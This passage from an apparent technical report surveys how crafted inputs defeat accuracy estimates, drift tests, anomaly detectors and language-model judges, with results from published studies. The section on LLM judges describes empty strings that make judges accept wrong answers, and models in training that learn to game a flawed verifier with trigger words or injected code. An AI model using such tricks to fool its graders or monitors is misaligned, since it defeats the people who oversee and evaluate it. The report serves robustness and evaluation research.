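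*Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses distance from the decision boundary to estimate accuracy. It runs the model 50 times on each input, switching off a random part of the network each time, and records how often the runs agree. It then groups inputs with similar agreement into buckets and uses labelled test data to measure the accuracy in each bucket. One estimate of overall accuracy weights the bucket accuracies by the number of new inputs in each bucket. A second compares the share of new inputs on which all runs agree with the same share in the test data. The final figure is the average of the two estimates.

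Across 13 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, the final figure was between 0.03 and 2.60 points from the true value. Much of this precision comes from errors that cancel. On one larger network, each of the two estimates was off by about seven points on average, but their mean was off by 0.27. This happens because the bucket estimate is usually too high and the unanimity estimate usually too low. An attack that moves inputs into the unanimous bucket raises both estimates at once, so their errors no longer cancel.

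Few studies seem to have tested these estimators under attack. Garg and colleagues used corruptions, re-collected datasets, drawings and unfamiliar subgroups. Chen and colleagues used changes of source and corruptions, and Hu and colleagues used the 13 corruptions. No attacker chose any of these inputs. Lee and colleagues do use crafted perturbations, but as part of their estimator, which searches near each input for a point where the model's answer is least stable. The case against label-free estimates under attack therefore rests mainly on how they work, not on measured failures.

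A theorem by Garg and colleagues also supports this. They proved that even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without assuming something about how the data changed. Suppose a clinic's model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever. Last year half the patients had flu. Of those, 90% had a fever, as did 20% of the others, so the model was right for 85% of patients. This winter the share of patients with a fever has risen from 55% to 76%, and no test results are back yet.

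If flu has become more common but causes fever as often as before, then 80% of patients have flu and the model is right for 88% of all patients. If instead more patients have a fever but fever is as reliable a sign of flu as it was last year, the model is right for about 83.5%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so no method can use them to estimate the accuracy correctly in both.

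Assumptions about how new inputs relate to the labelled data are often reasonable when the inputs change because of winter or a different scanner, but they are much harder to defend when somebody is choosing the inputs. One common assumption is that the relation between input and true label stays the same and that the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones. A crafted image of a cat meets the first condition because it is still a cat, but its exact pattern of pixels may be unlike anything in the labelled data, in which case those data can't be used to judge how the model performs on such images.

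### Do drift tests notice an attack?

A more modest approach is to test only whether the inputs have changed, without estimating accuracy. Out-of-distribution detectors check each input separately and have their own weaknesses. Drift tests compare whole batches and catch attacks in some conditions.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For the attack they altered a tenth, half or all of the test images with a single step along the gradient. The best test ran each image through the classifier, collected the probabilities for the ten classes, and applied a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class, with a stricter alarm level to allow for making ten comparisons. They also tried a joint test on images that a network had compressed to 32 numbers. These are the shares of runs in which each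 test detected the attack:

| Test images | Separate tests on class probabilities | Joint test on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 27% |
| 500 | 77% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | not run |

An operator with a suitable test and enough images will often notice a crude attack on a large share of inputs, but detection is less reliable when the share is small. Across all the kinds of change tested, crafted or not, the best test at 1,000 images detected 84% of cases when every image had changed but only 54% when a tenth had.

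Even a tenth is ten times the 1% share in the running example, and a short calculation suggests how drift tests would handle the smaller share. Let p be the share of attacked inputs, F the cumulative distribution of one class probability on ordinary inputs, and H the same distribution on attacked inputs. The mixed stream has the distribution (1 − p)F + pH, which differs from F by p(H − F). Since H − F is at most 1 in absolute value, the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed to detect can't exceed p, however strange the attacked inputs are.

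For ten tests with an overall false-alarm risk of one in twenty, the alarm level is about 1.73 × √(2/n) when each of the two samples has n inputs, or 7.7% at n = 1,000 and 2.4% at n = 10,000. It falls to 1% only at about 60,000 inputs per sample, so with smaller samples the test can't reliably detect an attack on 1% of inputs. Labels are far more informative here, because 10,000 were enough to show that accuracy had fallen.

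Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks. It reduces each image to a few numbers, and many different images reduce to the same ones, so the inputs can change while the numbers stay the same. Their attack was also static, meaning it was not designed to avoid the drift test.

An alarm from a drift test is hard to interpret, too. The best-known split of MNIST into training and test images set off the alarm with no tampering, apparently because people had drawn the sixes at a slightly different angle, and the classifier still worked well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest following up an alarm by labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new batch and checking the model on those, which takes far fewer labels than measuring accuracy on every input.

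### Changes that a drift detector cannot see

Most drift detectors treat change as independent of the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) criticises this assumption because an attacker's changes depend on the deployed classifier, and the attacker may also try to evade the detector.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies exactly which changes a large class of detectors will miss. These detectors compare a reference window of data with a current window. Suppose both windows are 100 readings long and slide along the stream together, and the stream alternates between 50 readings from one source and 50 from another. Every stretch of 100 readings then contains 50 from each source, so the two windows always hold the same mixture even though the data keep changing.

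Suppose the stream at time t draws from distribution P with probability f(t) and from Q otherwise. Two adjacent sliding windows of length l miss the change whenever f repeats with period l. A reference window fixed at the start misses it only if f repeats with period l after that window ends and has the same average as it did inside the window. A reference window that keeps growing misses it only if f stays constant once monitoring has begun, which is a much stricter condition. These results assume unlimited data and hold for any statistical test, because there is no difference between the two windows to detect.

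If the attacker in the earlier example repeats the same pattern every week, a monitor that compares each week with the one before will detect no change, because both weeks contain the same mix of clean and attacked inputs, even though one input in seven is under attack every Friday.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic streams of 1,000 readings, running each setting 500 times. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, which should have been close to zero because the data did change. For the periodic stream, sliding windows gave values between 0.27 and 0.39 in most runs, and a fixed reference window of 100 readings gave 0.28 to 0.63, so neither came close to raising an alarm. A fixed window of 150 readings detected the change in the same stream every time or nearly every time, as did the growing windows. Theory and experiment disagreed in one of the combinations tested.

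The 150-reading result suggests that running several detectors with different windows is an easy precaution, since a change has to fit all of them to stay hidden. This trick does not work on detectors that look for any change inside a single window. Hinder and colleagues also warn that such streams may be numerically unstable, so someone with imperfect control over the data might not be able to hide a change for long.

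Some detectors run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each sensor separately, so they miss changes in how the sensors vary together. If two pressure gauges used to rise and fall together and now move in opposite directions, each gauge's readings can keep the same distribution, and the test won't detect the change.

Engineers sometimes deliberately design a monitor to ignore certain changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows, their monitor raised alarms at weekends. With one-week windows, it no longer reacted to the cycle and mainly flagged the leak, as an operator would want. However, it will also miss anything else that repeats every week.

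Drift alarms matter even more when a system acts on them automatically. Many systems for streaming data retrain themselves when the detector flags a change, so an attacker who influences the detector also influences the next version of the model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attacks that feed such a system misleading examples to slow, exaggerate or stop its adaptation. The danger is greatest where labels are scarce, because a false drift can make the operator use them on the wrong inputs.

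## Can crafted inputs make a poor system look good?

An attack can also raise measured accuracy. A₁ can exceed A₀ in the formula for observed accuracy, (1 − p)·A₀ + p·A₁. If somebody alters inputs so that the model gets them right, measured accuracy rises, and a model that should fail a test may pass it.

Crafted inputs can make even a classifier that has learned nothing look accurate. Suppose the 3,072 weights of the linear classifier from earlier still have size 0.01 but their signs are random. If the colour values in ordinary images typically lie about 0.25 above or below mid-grey, and inputs are measured from mid-grey, its scores cluster around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and it is right half the time. Changing every input by 0.03 in the right directions still moves the score by 0.92, about 6.6 times that standard deviation. Anyone who knows the images' true labels can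 therefore make this classifier get every image right.

### Hypocritical examples

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs hypocritical examples, the reverse of adversarial examples. The attacker starts from a misclassified input and changes it, within the budget ε, so that the model outputs the true label. As before, the attacker takes many small gradient steps, but each step lowers the loss for the true label instead of raising it.

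Tao and colleagues tested five versions of the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They left one untrained, trained three on flawed data and trained the last on good data. They altered the test images within the usual limit of 8/255.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 8.5% | 82.6% |
| Images replaced with random pixels | 8.6% | 99.8% |
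| Labels replaced with random ones | 9.8% | 100% |
| Images perturbed to cause errors later | 11.1% | 100% |
| Good images and labels | 94.4% | 100% |

Guessing would score 10%. The model trained on random labels does no better on clean test images, but it makes no mistakes when the images are altered in ways a person wouldn't notice. If a buyer required 99.9% accuracy, all five models would fail on clean images, but three would pass on altered ones.

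The result holds on other datasets. Accuracy for models trained on random labels rose from 9.8% to 100% on photographs of house numbers, from 1.0% to 99.8% on a dataset with 100 classes, and from 0.5% to almost 100% on one with 200. Results for untrained networks varied more. A simple one reached 99.6% on CIFAR-10, a much deeper one reached only 40.6%, and ResNet-18 reached only 4.5% on the 200-class dataset. Tao and colleagues suggest that poorly scaled starting weights may explain this. Training seems to make a network easier to manipulate with crafted inputs, even when the labels are random.

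### How many errors can an attacker hide?

Tao and colleagues define hypocritical risk as

E[ max 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the formula for robust accuracy with a maximum in place of the minimum, so it gives the model's best-case accuracy. Inputs that the model already gets right count towards it. A more useful figure is h, the hypocritical risk on misclassified inputs alone, which is the share of errors that somebody could hide. If e is the clean error rate, then

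best-case accuracy = 1 − e(1 − h)

Adversarial risk is the error rate under the worst allowed changes, or one minus robust accuracy. It equals e + (1 − e)a, where e is the clean error rate and a is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker can spoil. The formula leaves out h because adversarial risk counts every clean error as a failure, whether or not an attacker could hide it. Two models with the same clean and robust accuracy can therefore differ in how many of their errors an attacker can hide.

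Instability, which Uesato and colleagues used, covers both directions. It equals (1 − e)a + e·s, where s is the share of errors for which some allowed change alters the output. Since s is at least as large as h, training that reduces instability should limit both attacks.

### What robust training prevents

Tao and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with two alternatives. TRADES penalises any change in the output within the budget, while their own method, THRM, penalises only changes towards the true label. A penalty weight sets how much either method gives up in clean accuracy. These are results for ResNet-18 on good CIFAR-10 data:

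| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best-case accuracy | Errors an attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 52.0% | 84.1% | 96.9% | 81% |
| TRADES, usual penalty | 53.3% | 81.1% | 95.2% | 75% |
| TRADES, heaviest penalty | 47.8% | 65.8% | 79.3% | 39% |
| THRM, heaviest penalty | 43.6% | 73.7% | 85.9% | 46% |

Even with the heaviest penalty, attackers could still hide more than a third of errors, and the penalty lowered TRADES's clean accuracy by about 29 points. THRM had a better tradeoff between accuracy and hidden errors. At a clean accuracy of about 76%, an attacker could hide 52% of its errors, compared with 60% for TRADES. For a network designed for provable robustness, nearly half of the errors were guaranteed to be impossible to hide with any attack within the budget, but the network did worse than the other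 two methods against the attacks that Tao and colleagues ran.

Adversarial training was much better at preventing the underlying fault. When trained on the perturbed images, an ordinary model had 11% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained model had 83%. But all these methods work only if the developer uses them, and a developer who wants to pass off a bad model has no reason to.

A buyer could instead test robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could inflate that figure too, but the inflation is limited if the attacker changed each image by at most ε and the tester searches every change of up to ε. The search then includes the original image, so any image the model originally got wrong still counts as an error. Exact robust accuracy on the altered images therefore can't exceed clean accuracy on the originals. This limit doesn't hold if the attacker makes larger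 changes than the tester searches, and a real test may report a higher figure because its search is imperfect.

### Who could alter the test data?

The attacker in these experiments knew the finished model's weights, the true labels and the test images, and could change the images before the test. Tao and colleagues did not study whether images crafted for one poor model would also make another look good.

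A supplier has the weights and an obvious motive, but usually has easier ways to cheat. A supplier who provides the test images can leave out the hard ones or train on them, and one who runs the test can misreport the result. Perturbations are useful mainly when the buyer runs the test honestly and looks through the images, but the supplier handled the files first. A contractor who collects or labels the data has the images and labels but normally not the weights, so would need the supplier's help or an attack that transfers between models.

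Tao and colleagues give two examples of outsiders. One posts altered images on the web, where developers gather test data. The other poses as a road cleaner and alters a stop sign on a fixed test route for self-driving cars. Both scenarios seem much less likely. An image posted before the model existed can't have been crafted for it. The experiments changed pixel values directly, whereas a change to a sign would also have to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

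The number of images an attacker must alter also depends on how bad the model is. If the pass mark is 90%, an attacker must alter at least 80% of the test set to lift the 9.8% model to that level. For a model at 85%, the attacker needs to alter only 5% of the images if they can identify the ones it gets wrong, or a third if they must choose at random. A model just below the pass mark is the more realistic danger, and it is also harder to catch. Testing on 20 images that the supplier has never handled would expose the 9.8% model, which would get about two right. Telling 85% from 90% takes about 250 such images for an 80% chance of success.

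### Language models as judges

A score can be far easier to inflate when a language model marks the answers. A developer gives this judge a question, a reference answer and a response, and the judge outputs yes or no. A false positive here is a wrong answer marked as right, so, unlike a high false-alarm rate, a high false-positive rate makes the system being marked look better.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they found the problem when a training run failed. The model being trained had started to produce very short responses such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. They then tried ten such empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table compares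 the false-positive rates with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test built from human annotations.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
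| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (Zhao and colleagues' repair) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, a system that answered every question with a colon would score 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Ordinary validation does not reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B score almost equally on VerifyBench, and their agreement with human markers is 0.88 and 0.90 respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

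These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist these particular strings, but an attacker can look for others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a search through a judge's own likely outputs that found strings with false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound. More realistic strings, added to a response, produced false-positive rates between 27.5% and 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

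To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Most of the gain in the table seems to come from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM starts from the same Qwen2.5-7B model as Master-RM but trains only on those examples, which lowers the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the other 20,000 lowers it to 0.1% and matters more in the worst case. Nobody optimised the ten test strings against Master-RM, so this was a static test.

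Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem and comparing its own answer with the reference. On general reasoning questions the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers to such questions make no sense to a judge that can't see the question. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority verdict of five attempts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A panel of different judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

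### When the judge also trains the model

Many developers use such verdicts as rewards. The model produces several responses to a question, a verifier marks each 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The verifier may be a language model, a set of software tests or a rule for comparing answers. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so responses that exploit its errors can emerge without an outside attacker.

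Random errors often do limited harm. If the verifier accepts a share F of wrong answers and rejects a share M of right ones, the average reward is F for a wrong answer and 1 − M for a right one. The model learns from the difference, J = 1 − F − M. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi report, a smaller J slows learning and a negative J reverses it. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

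Errors that depend on a feature of the response are more dangerous, since the model can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums, where software can always compute the right answer. They then changed the verifier to also accept any response containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up the output.

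The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it would harm training. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted answers within a fixed distance of the true one, on either side. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy stopped improving. They then halved the accepted range by keeping only one side. The one-sided verifier started with a lower false-positive rate but led to worse results, so a developer choosing between the two on that rate would have picked the worse one.

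Egashira and colleagues tried to fix this by switching to the correct verifier at regular intervals. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough when accuracy had only stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model usually kept the feature that triggered false positives and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The models were small and the faults were artificial, so these intervals may not apply to other tasks.

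Accidental faults in judges and tests have had mixed effects on training. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another study, weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models exploited a verifier's errors more when the same false positive worked across many prompts, and stopped doing so when each prompt had its own copy of the model. If that holds generally, strings such as "Thought process:" are especially harmful, because judges accept them for many kinds of questions.

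Developers can sometimes fix a particular weakness. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to insert increasingly complex code into its actions. This code led the language-model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped this in later runs.

### Which way the error goes

Judges can also reject correct work. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three open models to check worked solutions to simple equations. The models rejected between 2% and 8% of correct solutions with conventional steps, but between 76% and 85% of those with valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides first. Nobody chose these steps to fool the models, but someone could do so to make a good system look bad. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on fuller explanations raised its acceptance of unusual correct solutions from 16%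 to 86%, but reduced the share of incorrect ones it caught from 68% to 29%.

An attacker who can alter the test images can give an image classifier any accuracy from 0% to 100% by mixing changes that cause errors with changes that hide them. Tao and colleagues' well-trained ResNet-18 scores 94% on clean images, 0% on images altered to cause errors and 100% on images altered to hide them, with the same limit on how much each image can be changed. Adversarial training narrows the range to between 52% and 97%. An operator who suspects tampering can't correct for it by subtracting a safety margin from the measured accuracy, because the true accuracy may be higher or lower.

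## Why do anomaly detectors fail under the same perturbations?

An operator who can't trust measured accuracy may try to detect unfamiliar or altered inputs instead. Safety engineers already depend on such detectors. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, covers only the conditions its developers planned for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as a way to tell when an autonomous system has left those conditions. But most of these detectors are neural networks or use measurements taken from one, so a crafted perturbation can change the detector's result as well as the model's output.

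### From an input to an anomaly score

A detector reduces each input to one number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. These are common ways to compute it:

- Maximum class probability uses the classifier's own confidence. If the classifier gives class k the probability Fₖ(x), the anomaly score is 1 − max Fₖ(x). The idea is that an unfamiliar input should leave the classifier undecided.
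- Mahalanobis distance uses the features z that the network computes just before its final layer. The developer records the mean μₖ of these features for each class and their shared covariance Σ. The score is the smallest value of (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ) over the classes. This is a squared distance to the nearest class, and it gives more weight to directions in which normal inputs hardly vary.
- Reconstruction error comes from a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Because the network has practised only on normal inputs, it should rebuild abnormal ones badly. The score is ‖x − r(x)‖², where r(x) is the rebuilt version.

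An alarm is a yes-or-no decision, like a class label, but a smooth function of the input lies behind both. For any of these scores S,

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + ∇S(x)·δ

This is the earlier approximation with the anomaly score S in place of the loss, so an attacker can lower S by moving every input by ε in the direction that reduces it.

In the linear classifier with 3,072 weak inputs, for example, the score averages 0.31 in one class and −0.31 in the other, so a score near zero means low confidence. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the score is within 0.2 of zero flags about 3% of normal images. It also flags nearly every unfamiliar image whose pixels favour neither class, because their scores cluster around zero. An attacker can get one of these unfamiliar images past the detector by changing each colour value by only 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. With changes of up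 to 0.03, the attacker can push the image's score to about 0.92, further from zero than that of any normal image, so the detector's AUROC drops from almost 1 to almost 0.

An AUROC of 0 means the detector ranks every attacked abnormal image as more normal than every normal one. Reversing the score would not fix the detector, because it would then misclassify all the unaltered abnormal images.

### Which inputs does the attacker change?

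The attack in this example does not change the false-positive rate, because that rate depends only on normal inputs and the attacker altered only abnormal ones.

The pump detector from the beginning of the report raised 135 alarms, 90 of them correct. If an attacker disguises all 100 faulty readings as healthy, only the 45 false alarms remain. An operator who follows up the alarms and assumes that readings that raise no alarm are normal will estimate the false-positive rate at 45 / 1,000, or 4.5%. Before the attack, the same method gave 4.9%. The estimate has improved slightly, although the detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero. The share of alarms that are correct has also fallen to zero, but an operator could attribute that to a month with no faults.

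An attacker can also alter normal inputs to cause deliberate false alarms, or alter both kinds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate the two directions with road signs. A slightly altered mailbox gets past the detector, and the car's classifier then takes it for a stop sign. A slightly altered stop sign sets off the detector, and the car rejects it. They measure both failures with a single worst-case error:

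½ × ( E over normal x [ max 1{alarm at x + δ} ] + E over abnormal x [ max 1{no alarm at x + δ} ] )

As with robust accuracy, the worst δ within the budget decides the result for each input.

Attacks on both normal and abnormal inputs are the hardest to withstand because the attacker can move the two sets of scores toward each other, which has much the same effect as doubling the perturbation budget. An operator should therefore choose the test that fits the threat. Someone smuggling a prohibited item past a scanner controls only the abnormal input, so a test that attacks both kinds of input may be too pessimistic for that case.

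### What attacks do to the scores

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and six other image collections as the abnormal data. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, a single brightness step. One detector combines outlier exposure with ODIN. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on a large set of unrelated images. ODIN rescales the classifier's probabilities and slightly adjusts each input before scoring it. The detection rates in the table use a threshold that lets 95% of normal images pass, so the false-positive rate is 5% throughout.

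| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | Detection rate, unaltered | Detection rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.916 | 0.103 | 48.3% | 0.02% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.885 | 0.325 | 69.0% | 10.3% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.343 | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial training on normal images | 0.872 | 0.667 | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.927 | 95.5% | 58.4% |

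Outlier exposure and ALOE, each combined with ODIN, perform almost identically on unaltered images. Under attack, outlier exposure misses 99% of abnormal images, while ALOE misses 42%.

ALOE is Chen and colleagues' own training method. It extends adversarial training to both kinds of image by minimising

E over normal x [ max loss(x + δ, true class) ] + ½ × E over outliers x [ max loss(x + δ, equal probabilities) ]

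The first term trains the network to classify altered normal images correctly, and the second trains it to favor no class on altered outliers. Training on altered normal images alone gave much weaker protection, as the fourth row shows.

The benefit depended on the data. When CIFAR-100 supplied the normal images, ALOE with ODIN had an AUROC of 0.666 under attack and detected only 11.5% of abnormal images. On traffic signs, plain ALOE still detected 99.3%. The traffic-sign results also show that the AUROC can be misleading. Under attack, the detection rate of the detector based on maximum class probability fell from 98.9% to 2.4%, but its AUROC was still 0.733, which might seem mediocre but usable.

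### A larger budget

A budget of one brightness step is very small. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, repeated the test at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They attacked normal images, abnormal images and both, and averaged the results over eight collections of abnormal images. Two of the detectors in the table use a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that did very well on unaltered images.

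| Detector | Unaltered | Normal images attacked | Abnormal images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, maximum class probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, maximum class probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector with the best AUROC on unaltered images, 0.995, is the worst of the four when the attacker can alter both kinds of image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained ALOE at the larger budget, but it still did worse than chance when both kinds were altered. A detector's resistance to changes of 1/255 is therefore weak evidence that it will resist larger changes that are still hard to see.

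The proposed method, ATD, relies on a discriminator, a network trained only to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, rather than on a classifier's confidence scores. The discriminator receives features from an adversarially trained classifier instead of raw pixels. A second network generates imitations of normal features, which give the discriminator a wider range of abnormal examples than any fixed collection of images would. The discriminator also trains on attacked normal images and attacked outliers.

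The robust features were essential. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC with both sides under attack fell from 0.693 to 0.029. A monitor that uses features from a fragile model is also fragile, even if developers train the monitor itself carefully.

The comparison probably understates ATD's advantage, because ATD was tested against attacks of 100 steps and the other detectors against attacks of only 10. But 0.693 is still far below 0.943, and with CIFAR-100 as the normal data it fell to 0.553, barely above chance. ATD did better against attackers who could not use its gradients. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues crafted images against other detectors and transferred them to ATD, its AUROC stayed at 0.865 or above. These attacks took a single step, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who can query ATD many times.

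### Attacks aimed at the wrong model

Some earlier tests had reported much better robustness because they attacked the classifier and then measured the detector. An attack on the classifier is designed to cause a wrong label, so any change in the anomaly score is a side effect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, an earlier defence, with attacks on the classifier and with attacks on the detector. OSAD's original evaluation had attacked only the classifier.

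| Defence | Figure | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classification accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| OSAD | Detector's AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classification accuracy | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| ATD | Detector's AUROC | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Each component performs worst when the attack targets it. A direct attack makes OSAD's detector little better than guessing, but a buyer who saw only the first column would think it worked fairly well.

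Conversely, out-of-distribution detectors can miss attacks on the classifier. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to fool the classifier and ran nine detectors on them. The detectors flagged between 4.0% and 13.0% of the altered images, when they would flag about 5% of unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, the detector based on maximum class probability flagged 0.06% of the attacked images, so it scored them as more normal than ordinary images. This fits the earlier argument that a crafted input can make a classifier confidently wrong.

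Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the detectors. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they count it as normal data and think a detector is right to pass it. That definition is reasonable for a researcher, but an operator who bought the detector to protect against tampering will mostly not get that protection.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test detectors more severely. *HALO* (2025), for instance, uses a budget of 8/255, attacks both normal and abnormal images, and adapts the attack to each detector's scoring method. Detectors' results on such tests have improved only slowly since ATD.

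*RODEO* (2025) trains its detector on artificial outliers designed to suit the normal data. It reports results under a 1,000-step attack with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

| Abnormal images | ATD, unaltered | ATD, attacked | RODEO, unaltered | RODEO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.988 | 0.893 | 0.969 | 0.831 |
| Flowers | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.887 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.960 | 0.681 | 0.990 | 0.851 |
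| Places (scenes) | 0.925 | 0.598 | 0.962 | 0.702 |
| TinyImageNet (everyday objects) | 0.880 | 0.461 | 0.851 | 0.463 |

Across all the datasets tested, the average AUROC under attack was 0.695 for RODEO, 0.684 for ATD, 0.278 for ALOE and 0.016 for a vision transformer. RODEO is clearly better than ATD on pictures of scenes, but both do worse than chance on TinyImageNet, whose photographs look most like CIFAR-10's. People are also most likely to miss abnormal inputs that resemble normal ones.

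Learning from a single normal class is harder still. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* treats each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories in turn as normal. Its detector averaged 0.769 on unaltered images and 0.517 under a 100-step attack. An attacker without access to the detector's gradients lowered the average only to 0.746. Under the 100-step attack, scores for individual categories ranged from 0.296 to 0.755.

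A different approach avoids retraining altogether. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) start from an existing detector whose score is higher for more normal inputs. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an input many times and scores every noisy copy. It takes the median score M and measures instability by the median distance D of the scores from M. On normal inputs the scores should stay close together, and on abnormal ones they should scatter. Let T be the level that 95% of normal inputs exceed. An input with M below T keeps the score M, and any other input receives

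M + (M − T) × λ / D

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. The condition on T matters because some very unfamiliar inputs have scores that are stable but low, and a bonus for stability alone would make them look normal.

Stoica and colleagues point out that earlier methods based on perturbing the input resisted attacks in one direction but not the other. They report that ROSS resists both and beats previous methods by up to 40 AUROC points (0.40 on the scale used here), though the typical gain is smaller. Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust but worsens its performance on unaltered images. The tests used gradient-based attacks, which they argue the median resists because ROSS does not compute it from gradients. This protection is limited because an attacker can often estimate a useful direction without an exact gradient.

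AUROC can stay fairly stable even when a detector's error rate at the threshold in use changes a lot. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a strong attack lowered its detector's AUROC by 6.72% but doubled the share of abnormal images the detector missed when 95% of normal ones passed. The paper notes that earlier work had overlooked this miss rate.

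### Detecting the perturbation itself

Some detectors check for signs that somebody has altered an ordinary input, rather than for unfamiliar objects. This seems easier than classifying the altered input correctly, because the detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Researchers hoped that crafted images had some property that natural images lack.

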